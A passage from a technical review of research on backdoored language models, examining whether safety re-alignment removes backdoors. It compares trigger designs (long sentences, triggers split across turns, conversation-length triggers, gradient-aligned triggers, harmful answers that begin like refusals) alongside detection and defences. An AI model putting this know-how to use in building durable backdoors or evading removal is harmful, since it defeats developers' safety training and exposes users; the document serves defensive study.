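The discrepancy may come from what they measured. Their formula takes gradients with respect to the final layer's embeddings (the list of numbers that layer produces for each token), but training changes the weights. Their pseudocode doesn't quite match the formula, because it takes gradients with respect to the weights. Gradients that are similar in the embeddings need not be similar in the weights. For example, if the two embedding gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −0.5), their dot product is +0.5. If the second coordinate is twice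 as sensitive to the weights as the first, it counts four times as much in the weight gradients, and the dot product becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The weight gradients could therefore conflict even when the embedding gradients have a similarity of 0.20.

Two backdoors are also too few to establish a trend, and their triggers differed in more than gradient similarity. Cui and colleagues tested another trigger optimised only to make the planted answer likely. It kept 91% of its effect in their smallest model, so optimising a trigger for any purpose may help it survive. But in a model three times that size it kept only 4%, while the gradient-aligned trigger still worked every time. This makes gradient alignment a more convincing explanation, although they did not report the other trigger's gradient similarity.

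They also offer a theorem. With L_c as the loss on the clean task, it states that

|L_b − L_c| ≤ βD √(2 − 2 cos φ)

where β limits how steep the losses can be, D is the diameter of the space of embeddings, and φ is now the angle between the two embedding gradients. If the gradients point in exactly the same direction, the right side is zero, so the two losses would have to be equal.

This can't be right in general. If L_b is always L_c + 5, the two losses have identical gradients everywhere, yet they differ by 5. The proof adds up the difference between the gradients along a path but leaves out the difference between the losses at the start. It also treats the gradients as equally long. Gradients of lengths 1 and 0.1 can point in the same direction, and the losses will still drift apart. A sound version would be

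|L_b(E) − L_c(E)| ≤ |L_b(E₀) − L_c(E₀)| + D · max |G_b − G_c|

Here E₀ and E are the start and end of the path, and G_b and G_c are the embedding gradients along it. If the gradients are similar in both length and direction all along the path, they can therefore limit how much the gap between the two losses changes, but not how large the gap is.

Persistence depends less on this gap than on how L_b changes during later training, which a corollary to the theorem addresses. For an update of length Δ, it gives

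L_b(θ + δθ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − vΔG cos φ

where G is the maximum length of the embedding gradients and v is a constant that relates embeddings to weights. This is essentially the first-order argument with an allowance for curvature. The proof replaces the actual lengths of the gradients with their maximum, which exaggerates the protective last term when the cosine is positive, so the inequality doesn't hold in general. Even with perfect alignment, the bound only guarantees that the backdoor won't weaken if the update is short enough for the last term to outweigh the curvature term. It also assumes that the update follows the gradient of the clean task. Training on other tasks, such as mathematics or code, falls outside the proof, even though the aligned backdoors survived that too.

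### Where backdoors sit in the network

Researchers can also study why some backdoors survive by finding the parts of a network that produce the backdoor behaviour and asking whether re-alignment would change them. They find these parts mainly by disabling a part and checking whether the behaviour stops, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

Some backdoors depend on a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B to contain backdoors that changed a classification, produced a fixed refusal or unlocked harmful answers. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the ASR by about 90%. They also derived a single vector from these heads. Adding it to one internal state raised the ASR to nearly 100% on prompts without the trigger, and subtracting it lowered the ASR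 on triggered prompts to as little as 0.39%. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling individual heads in the most important layers of a Qwen model lowered the ASR by 38% to 60%.

These reductions may look more complete than they are. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the head-disabling results of Yu and colleagues but points out that the usual test checks for one exact output. The test therefore counts the backdoor as removed even if the model still gives the planted refusal in slightly different words.

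The French trigger in Gaperon, which its developers planted during pretraining, is more spread out. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the trigger's effect through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the input, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The feed-forward block in the final layer turns the signal into French and accounts for about 62%. In many of the layers between, a classifier trained to recognise French labels the internal state as English, although disrupting that state stops the switch. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) also found that feed-forward blocks were the most important part of a backdoor. The results may differ from those of Yu and colleagues because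 the Gaperon backdoor was planted in pretraining instead of fine-tuning, but the models, behaviours and methods differed too.

The Gaperon triggers also use attention heads that the model needs for ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. Across three model sizes, the two lists shared three to six heads, far more than chance would produce. Training that disrupted these shared heads would risk damaging the model's French or German, while training on English answers puts little pressure on them to change.

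Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. If they do, a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers might rely on the model's ordinary ability to follow requests, which the helpful half of the re-alignment data is meant to preserve. Re-alignment would then have to break the link between the trigger and that ability. Lasnier and colleagues found that the model recognises the trigger within the first quarter of its layers, and training on data without the trigger may do little to change that recognition. For example, training normally does not update a token's entry in the table that converts input tokens into numbers if the token never appears in the data.

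Features that reliably detect a trigger may not control the behaviour it sets off. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke down Gaperon's internal states into many separate features and tested each kind. Features in the attention and feed-forward blocks often identified triggered prompts reliably, but disabling them rarely stopped the language switch. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, disabling a selected set of features cut the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points, and activating one caused up to 95% of untriggered prompts to continue in French.

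The same caution applies to the activation similarities of Cao and colleagues, because a large difference in activations between triggered and ordinary prompts does not necessarily cause the harmful answer. None of these studies appears to have re-aligned a backdoored model and tracked the heads or features that control its backdoor. That experiment could show whether backdoors survive because training leaves those heads or features unchanged.

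## Long triggers

Most of the backdoors that re-alignment removed from Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 had triggers of only a few words. When Cao and colleagues used triggers longer than the harmful request itself, the backdoors survived re-alignment much better. They attribute this to how differently the model processes such prompts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models. The long trigger kept almost all of its effect in one model but lost most of it in another.

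### Why an attacker can use a long trigger

Older backdoors in language models mostly targeted text classifiers, such as those that judge reviews. The attacker usually has to fool people as well as the classifier, so a poisoned review must still read like a review, and its trigger must be short and leave the meaning unchanged. *BadPrompt* (2022), one such attack, kept its triggers to between one and six tokens because longer ones are easier to notice, even though the attack success rate (ASR) rose with length.

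An attacker who wants harmful answers from a chat model both types the prompt and reads the answer, so there is no such reader to fool. The attacker cares only whether the answer is useful, and can add any amount of text to the request as long as the model can still identify the request.

Long triggers also have drawbacks for an attacker. They are very unlikely to appear in an ordinary person's request, so they don't suit an attack that needs victims to set off the backdoor themselves, as with the file-path triggers of Hu and colleagues. Software may also detect them. In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a simple filter that deletes words from an input one at a time and checks how much more predictable the rest becomes. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of untriggered inputs, the filter caught 71% of AdvBench prompts with a long trigger and 4% of those with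 a single-word trigger. On a second set of harmful prompts, it caught 60% of those with the long trigger and none with the single word. But when the trigger was a short phrase of rare words, it caught 62% of the AdvBench prompts and 87% of the second set, so wording matters as well as length.

### Results by model and level

Cao and colleagues tried two kinds of long trigger, random words and coherent sentences. They re-aligned the models at the same three levels as before. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench.

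| Model and trigger | Before | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, long words | 92.3% | 89.3% | 76% | 51.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, long sentence | 96.3% | 91% | 92% | 25.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, long words | 98.7% | 59.3% | 52.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, long sentence | 99% | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, long words | 91% | 94.3% | 88.7% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, long sentence | 96% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 72% |
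| Vicuna-7B, long sentence | 96.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 81.7% |

Level 2 had reduced the ASR for short triggers to below 15% in every model except Vicuna, but the ASR for the long sentence stayed above 80% in all four models. Even at level 3, which noticeably reduced utility, at least a quarter of the prompts with the long trigger still worked. The refusal rate without the trigger stayed above 98% throughout.

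The lowest ASR for the sentence trigger, 25.3% in Llama-2-7B, was measured on AdvBench. On the 50 TDC prompts, the same model still had an ASR of 60% after level 3. It answered 14% of those prompts without the trigger, so the trigger raised the rate by 46 percentage points, compared with about 24 on AdvBench. The re-alignment refusals came from AdvBench, so they may have suppressed the backdoor more on similar requests. This is only a guess, because no other model and trigger combination tested on both sets shows the same pattern.

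The comparison with short triggers is flawed because the attacker's training data contained more ordinary conversations for the short triggers than for the long ones. Hao and colleagues generally found that such data helped a backdoor survive. If that holds here, the extra conversations would have favoured the short triggers, so they don't explain why the long triggers did better.

### Length, position and style

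Cao and colleagues varied a long trigger's length, writing style and position relative to the request to find out which of these mattered. They planted each version in Llama-2-7B and re-aligned the model at level 1.

Longer triggers survived re-alignment better in every position. In the least favourable position, more than doubling the length raised the average ASR after re-alignment from 30% to 65%. In the most favourable position, the medium and longest triggers had ASRs of 93% and 94%, so the extra length made little difference against such light training.

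A trigger's position mattered at least as much as its length. Among the shortest of these triggers, changing only the position moved the average ASR from 30% to 78%. A trigger of a few random words kept an ASR of 42% after the same re-alignment, so making a trigger somewhat longer does not guarantee that the backdoor persists.

The evidence on style is weaker. Cao and colleagues conclude that coherent sentences last longer than random words, and the longest coherent triggers kept an average ASR above 85% after five passes. But they compare the best of three coherent styles with the best of two random ones, which gives the coherent group an extra chance at a high score. In the table above, the sentence clearly outlasted the words in Llama-2-13B, but after level 3 the two were nearly equal in GPT-3.5 and the words did better in Llama-2-7B.

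### How much of the trigger the model needs

A long trigger might work because of just one distinctive word. Cao and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B before re-alignment by deleting a share of the words in the sentence trigger, chosen at random again for each prompt.

If one word in the trigger activated the backdoor by itself, the ASR would be proportional to the chance that this word remained after the deletion. With half the words deleted, for example, the ASR would be half of 96.3%, or about 48%. The table compares this prediction with the results.

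| Words deleted | Predicted ASR if one word mattered | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| A quarter | 72% | 86.7% |
| Half | 48% | 63.3% |
| Three quarters | 24% | 8.3% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The measured ASR is higher than predicted when most of the trigger remains and lower when little of it does. This suggests that the model responds to many words together and needs a certain amount of the trigger, but not any particular word. In a second test that supports this, Cao and colleagues split the trigger into six consecutive pieces and tried each one alone. None had an ASR above 6.7%.

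These figures are rough. Every score except the 96.3% baseline is a multiple of one sixtieth, which suggests that the tests used only 60 prompts. If so, one answer changes a score by 1.7 percentage points, so the difference between a piece that scored 5% and one that scored 6.7% is not meaningful. The overall pattern is still too strong to be chance.

This redundancy may be another reason long triggers survive, besides the small overlap in activations described earlier. If re-alignment weakens the model's response to some of the words, the others may still be enough to activate the backdoor. That remains untested because Cao and colleagues did not repeat the deletions on a re-aligned model, which might need more of the trigger than before.

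Someone searching for an unknown trigger by trying single words or short phrases would probably miss a backdoor of this kind. But they wouldn't have to recover the exact text, since about half of the trigger's words were enough to make the model comply with most harmful requests.

### A reproduction on newer models

Zhang, Sun and colleagues used the original method to plant the long-trigger backdoor in three newer open-weight models, so that they could compare it with their own attack. They also planted a conventional backdoor through supervised training. They then re-aligned every model and measured the ASR on 208 AdvBench prompts.

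| Model | Conventional, before | Conventional, after | Long trigger, before | Long trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 0% | 97.1% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.0% | 1.4% | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Gemma4-12B | 1.4% | 0% | 22.0% | 1.4% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, re-alignment removed most of the long-trigger backdoor, though the model still complied with about 30 of the 208 triggered prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, it removed almost none of it. The long-trigger backdoor survived re-alignment better than the new attack's backdoor in that model, so it's hard to argue that Zhang, Sun and colleagues simply built a weak version of a rival method. The Gemma result is little evidence about removal because neither backdoor was properly implanted.

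As of December 2026, there appears to be no other published test of long triggers against ordinary re-alignment. Yi and colleagues planted long triggers in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, but they were testing a way to detect triggered inputs and did not re-align the models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested specialised defences on small models and concludes that a defence's success depends on the model's architecture and its existing safety training.

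### Why the results differ

The sentence trigger had an ASR of 92% on Llama-2-7B after level 2, while the long trigger had an ASR of 14.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. This difference needs an explanation.

Differences in measurement are unlikely to explain the different results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used a different model to judge the answers, but gave it almost the same rules, and the two teams found nearly the same ASR before re-alignment. The newer experiment always took the model's most probable next token, while the older one sampled tokens according to their probabilities. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried sampling on the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR fell only from 97.1% to 95.7%. They also found that re-alignment made the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer much more similar with and without the trigger, so the model itself had changed.

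Re-alignment had a larger effect on Llama-3.1-8B even though that model apparently received less training. At level 2, Llama-2-7B went through 420 examples five times, or 2,100 in all. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used 300 clean examples from the earlier work, apparently for three passes, or 900 in all. The settings of the smaller run could still have made it stronger, for instance through a higher learning rate or a larger share of refusals. Only 20 of the 420 examples in the older mixture were refusals, while Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe their examples only as clean instruction-following data.

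Differences between the models are the better-supported explanation. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B received the same kind of re-alignment, yet ended with attack success rates of 97.1% and 14.4%, respectively. The training was strong enough to change Qwen, since it nearly eliminated the conventional backdoor.

The older results also vary between models. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat come from the same pretrained network but differ in their later fine-tuning. After level 3, the sentence trigger had an ASR of 81.7% in Vicuna and 25.3% in Llama-2-7B-chat. Llama-2-7B-chat had received much more safety training than Vicuna, and re-alignment may work partly by restoring refusals the model already learned. If so, a model that was less safe before the attack would be harder to repair. One pair of models is too little evidence to establish this, and it doesn't explain why Qwen differs from Llama-3.1.

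A small difference could also have a large effect if the backdoor is close to failing. One further level of re-alignment took the sentence trigger in Llama-2-7B from 92% to 25.3%, after the previous two levels barely weakened it. Two similar models, or two runs on the same model, could end up on opposite sides of such a drop. Both teams appear to report single runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

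### How much re-alignment a long trigger withstands

The two sets of experiments cover six models in which a long trigger worked reliably before re-alignment. In all of them except Llama-3.1-8B, a long trigger still had an ASR above 80% after a moderate run (level 2 or the run of Zhang, Sun and colleagues). A moderate run is therefore likely to leave a long-trigger backdoor working, even if the same run would remove a short trigger.

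More re-alignment passes weaken long triggers, but by an unpredictable amount. After level 3, the ASR for the long triggers in these six models ranged from 25% to 82% on AdvBench, in every case higher than for a model without a backdoor. Falling utility is not a reliable sign to stop, because a long trigger can still work after utility starts to fall.

These limits apply to small re-alignment sets. Thousands of varied refusals might change more of how the model handles a triggered request, but no one appears to have tested a long trigger against such a set. For a user with enough computing power, a larger and more varied set is a more promising next step than many more passes over the same few refusals, but it may not work.

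## Triggers spread over several turns of a conversation

Each time a chat model replies, it reads the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. An attacker can therefore split a trigger across several messages, so that no single message contains all of it. Hao and colleagues planted such backdoors in two chat models, then re-aligned the models with nearly forty times as many examples, counting repeats, as were used in the run that removed most short triggers from Llama-2. The backdoors still worked most of the time.

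### A backdoor that needs two topics

Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it reply in German once a conversation has covered both gardening and trains. A user who asks only about tomatoes or only about train timetables still gets answers in English. A test that puts every question in a fresh conversation can't find this backdoor, however many questions it includes.

Hao and colleagues planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. In one version, the model refused a request on one harmful topic but then complied with a request on a second harmful topic. In the other, the model discussed a harmless topic normally, then complied with a harmful request on a second topic. When only one harmful topic came up, the backdoored models refused 88% to 96% of requests, compared with 94% or 95% for clean models.

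Splitting a trigger doesn't always hide it this well. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained two open-weight models to refuse harmless requests when two of the user's messages each contained one part of a trigger. One part alone set off the backdoor at most 11% of the time in Mistral-7B, but up to 60% of the time in Llama-3-8B, so anyone who happened to test one part on Llama would often have noticed the refusals.

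### How the number of possible triggers grows

Suppose an attacker chooses among K topics and wants the backdoor to open at the user's Nth message. That message must contain one of the topics, and each earlier message may contain one of them or none. The number of possible triggers is then

K (K + 1)^(N−1)

With 50 topics, there are 50 possible triggers for one message, 2,550 for two and 130,050 for three. With K topics and N messages, an attacker who uses exactly two different topics has K(K − 1)(N − 1) choices, because the first topic can come in any of the N − 1 earlier messages. For 50 topics and five messages, that is 9,800.

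These counts overstate how hard a search is, because the same topics in different positions are counted as different triggers. A backdoor that doesn't depend on position would respond to any of them. When Tong and colleagues swapped the two parts of their triggers in Mistral-7B, the ASR was still between 70% and nearly 100%. Position mattered when they put an extra turn between the parts. The ASR was then usually 50% to 76%, but twice it was below 30%.

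A user with a list of 50 topics could easily try all 2,450 ordered pairs in two-message conversations. But the attacker's topics may not be on the list, especially if one of them is harmless. Clean models also fail some of these tests. If a clean model complied 10% of the time, trying each pair once would produce about 245 false alarms, so the user would have to retest the suspicious pairs.

### What heavy re-alignment left behind

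Hao and colleagues re-aligned each model by training it for four passes on 10,000 helpful conversations and 10,000 refusals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), along with the ASR of a clean model trained on the same ordinary data without the poisoned conversations.

| Model and topics | Clean model | Backdoored | Re-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two harmful | 18% | 76% | 65% |
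| TinyLlama-1.1B, harmless then harmful | 8% | 86% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B, two harmful | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B, harmless then harmful | 3% | 93% | 71% |

Re-alignment lowered the ASR by 11 to 22 percentage points, but left it 47 to 68 points above the clean model's. A user would have noticed almost none of this, because Vicuna's refusal rate on other harmful topics was 98% before re-alignment and 97% or 98% after it, and the quality of its helpful answers barely changed.

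Each figure comes from only 100 test conversations, so an ASR of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points. Chance could explain the drop from 76% to 65%, but not the drop from 94% to 72%. The gap between the re-aligned and clean models is far larger than the margin of error in every row.

Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models retain a backdoor more persistently, because Vicuna had the higher ASR after re-alignment. But Vicuna's ASR was also higher before re-alignment, and it kept about 77% of that in both versions, while TinyLlama kept 86% and 80%. The results suggest that the larger model learned the backdoor better, but not that it retained more of it. Two models from different families are also too few to show an effect of size.

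Vicuna is also a poor model for showing that splitting a trigger makes it harder to remove. Cao and colleagues found that even a trigger of a few words still had an attack success rate of 40% in Vicuna after their heaviest re-alignment. TinyLlama provides clearer evidence because Hao and colleagues also tested an unsplit trigger on it.

### Why a single topic is easier to remove

Re-alignment cut the ASR of TinyLlama's single-topic backdoor to 10%, because the data included refusals on that topic. The clean model's rate was 4%, and with 100 test prompts the difference could be chance. A model with a two-topic backdoor already refuses when only one of the topics comes up, so training it on refusals for each topic separately doesn't contradict the backdoor. The data would need conversations in which both topics come up and the model still refuses.

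A backdoor triggered by a single harmful topic is also hard to hide, because a safety test that includes the topic would show the model complying with most requests about it, whereas a two-topic backdoor passes the same test.

Hao and colleagues based this comparison on an earlier attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, but their version is easier to remove than the original. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original attack, which makes a model respond to a chosen topic as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's request. The topic can be harmless and the effect subtle. For example, Yan, Yadav and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, to be negative about particular subjects. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Joe Biden and from 6%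 to 72% for OpenAI.

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests and still give negative answers about a politician. Re-alignment would probably weaken such a backdoor only if the helpful half of the data included fair answers on the same subject, which a user who doesn't know which subject the backdoor targets can't ensure. Yan and colleagues did not try re-alignment, but they did try adding to every request an instruction to avoid bias. This had almost no effect on the tone of Alpaca's answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

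Training on a large set of refusals is therefore likely to remove a single-topic backdoor for a common type of harm, but not one that plants an opinion or a product recommendation.

### Whether more data or different data helps

Hao and colleagues tested re-alignment on TinyLlama with two harmful topics, combining four sizes of the attacker's ordinary data with four sizes of the user's re-alignment data to give 16 re-aligned models. The backdoor generally weakened as the re-alignment data grew, but the attack success rate stayed above 50% even in the case most favourable to the user, with 40,000 re-alignment examples against the attacker's 10,000 ordinary ones.

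The data from a different source were 20,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. With these, the ASR fell somewhat further for both TinyLlama backdoors but again stayed above 50%.

A user should therefore prefer a large set that draws on several sources, including some that an attacker is less likely to have used. Such a set weakened the backdoor in these tests but didn't remove it. Hao and colleagues also recommend covering a wide range of harmful topics, but in their own results, covering topics one at a time removed the single-topic backdoor and not the two-topic ones.

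A more direct approach would be to join requests on different combinations of topics into single conversations and train the model to refuse every harmful request, whatever came before it. With 19 categories of harm, as in the re-alignment data of *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, there are 342 ordered pairs, so 10,000 two-topic conversations would cover each pair about 29 times. Other conversations could start with various harmless topics and end with a refusal. No one appears to have tested this against a two-topic backdoor, and it would be less thorough against one that needs three.

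### Both topics in one message

The backdoor may persist because it combines topics, rather than because it spreads them over separate turns. Hao and colleagues also planted a backdoor that a single message triggered if it contained both a harmless question and a harmful one. Re-alignment lowered the ASR only from 80% to 76% in a 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 81% to 74% in a 7-billion-parameter one. The clean models' rates were 22% and 18%.

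These figures aren't directly comparable with the main results, because the re-alignment used only 1,200 examples instead of 20,000. Using more examples might have removed more of the backdoor behavior. Still, a user who tests or trains only on multi-turn conversations could miss a combination of triggers that appears in one message.

Spreading a trigger over several turns does help the attacker conceal it. Joining two unrelated questions in one message changes the text noticeably. The combined message had an average similarity of 0.63 to the harmful question alone, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Each question can keep its ordinary wording if the two are asked in separate turns.

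### Triggers in the conversation itself

Later attacks use features of a conversation that don't depend on what the user writes about. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) used the number of turns as the trigger. Their models behaved normally for eight replies, then gave a fixed response from the ninth onwards. After clean fine-tuning, the ASR was still 95% to 97% in three of the four models and 71% in Mistral-7B. They designed the training method partly to make the backdoor last, so a simpler version might be easier to remove.

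The coverage of the re-alignment data may matter here too. Lu and colleagues note that UltraChat, a public dataset that Hao and colleagues also used, consists mainly of short conversations. Data from such a source would seldom reach the ninth turn, so the model would get few examples of how to respond there. A user can easily include longer conversations in both the training data and the tests. The user should measure the length of test conversations in turns as well as words, because a long conversation did not trigger the backdoor at the eighth turn, while a much shorter one did at the ninth.

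A conversation's length can also be a trigger. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, trained a model to send the conversation to an outsider once it grew long enough. In simulated chats with an ordinary user, the model attempted this in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 78% of trials at 700 tokens or more. As with the file-path trigger of Hu and colleagues, the attacker did not have to enter anything.

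In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues started with a model that had a length-triggered backdoor, which made it reveal the developer's hidden instructions. After they fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. Classifying news is a narrow task, so this result is weak evidence of how well the backdoor would survive re-alignment on varied conversations. To detect such backdoors, Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model similar requests at different lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour.

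The trigger can even be a word in the model's own earlier answer. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the user ask an innocent question that tended to elicit a particular word, then make a harmful request. The model complied with 84% to 100% of the harmful requests when the word had appeared in its first answer, and usually refused otherwise. Filters that looked for odd wording in the user's messages mostly failed, since those messages contained no trigger. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested only two-turn conversations and did not try re-alignment.

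An attacker can also spread the planted behaviour over several turns. Xia and colleagues tested one backdoor that made a counselling model steer users towards a chosen intervention over three replies. The attack counted as a success only if all three replies followed the attacker's plan. The attack success rate was 66% both before and after DPO, and 49% after PPO.

In a more open-ended version, they measured the share of the next 15 replies that pushed towards the attacker's goal. The share was 87% before re-alignment, 83% after DPO and 77% after PPO. These figures exaggerate the backdoor's effect, because a clean model continuing the same conversations pushed the same way in 60% of its replies. Even an honest counsellor tends to keep discussing treatment once a conversation has turned to it. The backdoor therefore added about 27 points, of which PPO may have removed roughly ten.

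As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested re-alignment on a newer chat model that has a two-topic backdoor. Results from TinyLlama and Vicuna may not carry over to newer models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that some attacks that work on older models are weaker or fail on newer ones, although it tested other kinds of attack.

### Defences that don't retrain the model

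Tong and colleagues propose changing how the model chooses each token. A model's intermediate layers can also produce predictions, and the defence scores each candidate token x by

log p_final(x) − log p_mid(x)

where p_final is the final layer's probability for the token and p_mid is that of a late intermediate layer. This penalises tokens that the intermediate layer already favours, which helps if the backdoor's output is strong in that layer. The defence needs no knowledge of the trigger and adds little computation.

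Across the triggers and models tested, the defence lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from between 63% and nearly 100% to between 0.35% and 32%, with a small loss in answer quality. The planted behaviour was one stock refusal, which is easy to suppress. Harmful answers vary much more, so the defence might not suppress them as well. In the published formula, the penalty is supposed to fade as the answer gets longer, but the fading factor cancels out when the scores are converted to probabilities. Anyone using the method should check how the code handles this.

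Some applications can avoid split triggers by not passing earlier messages to the model. For example, a tool that summarises one document at a time doesn't need the conversation history. Without the history, the model can't respond to a topic from an earlier turn, the number of turns or a word in its own previous answer. A trigger made of two topics could still work if both appear in the same message.

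## Backdoors designed to survive later training

Long triggers and two-topic triggers survive re-alignment largely because of the trigger itself, but an attacker can also design the backdoor to survive later training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes easy removal by simple re-alignment as a weakness of several earlier attacks, which gives attackers a reason to try this. Three teams have built such attacks, in sentiment classifiers, coding agents and chat models. Each attack outlasted ordinary backdoors in its team's own tests, but only the chat-model team tested its attack against re-alignment.

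### Triggers that agree with ordinary training

Cui and colleagues chose triggers whose training signal agrees with that of ordinary training. The resulting backdoors survived later training very well, although the gradient measurements don't fully explain why.

The models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and classified film reviews, but gave a stock refusal when the trigger was present. Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned them twice without the trigger. The first round used 5,000 clean film reviews, which is about the most direct way to overwrite such a backdoor. The second used maths and programming problems, with 2,000 clean reviews mixed in for the two larger models. The table gives persistence, the attack success rate (ASR) after later training divided by the ASR before it.

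| Model | Rare-word trigger, after round 1 | Chosen trigger, after round 1 | Chosen trigger, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 100% | 100% |

Persistence can be misleading when a backdoor starts out weak. The rare-word trigger in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an ASR of only 46% before any clean training, so there was less of an effect to remove. Cui and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the weights directly. Its persistence was 98% to 100% in the two larger models, but its ASR was only about 50% throughout. If the planted behaviour was one of the two ordinary labels, a clean model would show it about half the time, and the high persistence would not be evidence that a backdoor had survived.

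The chosen trigger weakened in one test. When Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the second round for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ASR fell to 67% and accuracy on untriggered reviews fell to 81%, compared with 100% and 88% when the reviews were included. Freezing part of the network also kept the ASR at 100%, with an accuracy of 95%. The methods that protected the model's existing ability therefore protected the backdoor too. This is a problem for re-alignment, because the helpful half of the data is meant to protect existing abilities.

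The result held when Cui and colleagues reversed the two rounds (98%) and when they attached the backdoor to maths problems instead of reviews (100%). However, none of these tests involved chat safety. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has to produce many different texts rather than one fixed sentence, so re-alignment might affect it differently.

### A retest on coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report weaker results for the same idea in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They adapted the method of Cui and colleagues to a 7-billion-parameter coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands. The trigger made the agent send a file of credentials to an outsider. After clean fine-tuning, the ASR was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary trigger. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the 12-point gap could be due to chance.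 The method may work less well on larger models and longer tasks, or the adaptation may have been worse than the original.

Their own attack trains an already backdoored model further, to establish the planted behaviour more firmly and make later training conflict with it less. In their main tests, the attacker had no access to the developer's training data. The developer first fine-tuned the model on successful coding sessions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving tasks.

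| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors all started at an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Clean fine-tuning removed most of their effect but never all of it, and reinforcement learning then changed little. The strengthened backdoors survived much better at every model size, although far from the near-perfect survival that Cui and colleagues reported. Their survival also depended on where the trigger appeared. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ASR after fine-tuning was 34% instead of 74% when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the session.

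Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model gave the planted command a probability well above 99% on triggered examples before fine-tuning, but afterwards one had an ASR of 20% and the other 74%. A test before fine-tuning would not have revealed this difference in durability, which is one reason that results from one planted backdoor may not carry over to another.

The clean version of the largest model solved 34% of a set of software tasks, but the version with the strengthened backdoor solved only 5%. Most of that loss came from planting the backdoor rather than strengthening it. A user could notice a drop this large by comparing the downloaded model's scores with those the original developer published, but the comparison wouldn't reveal the cause. A more careful attacker might avoid the drop.

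### Harmful answers that begin like refusals

In the attack most relevant to chat models, Zhang, Sun and colleagues made triggered answers resemble refusals at first and turn harmful only later. Re-alignment mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer to a harmful request, so it has little to correct in a model whose answers already begin like refusals.

The paper's standard re-alignment, three passes over 300 clean examples, removed the conventional backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B but barely affected the new one. The paper repeats the test on seven other models, including three with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

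| Model | ASR before | ASR after standard re-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.6% | 91.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 95.7% | at least 95.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| GLM-4-32B | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

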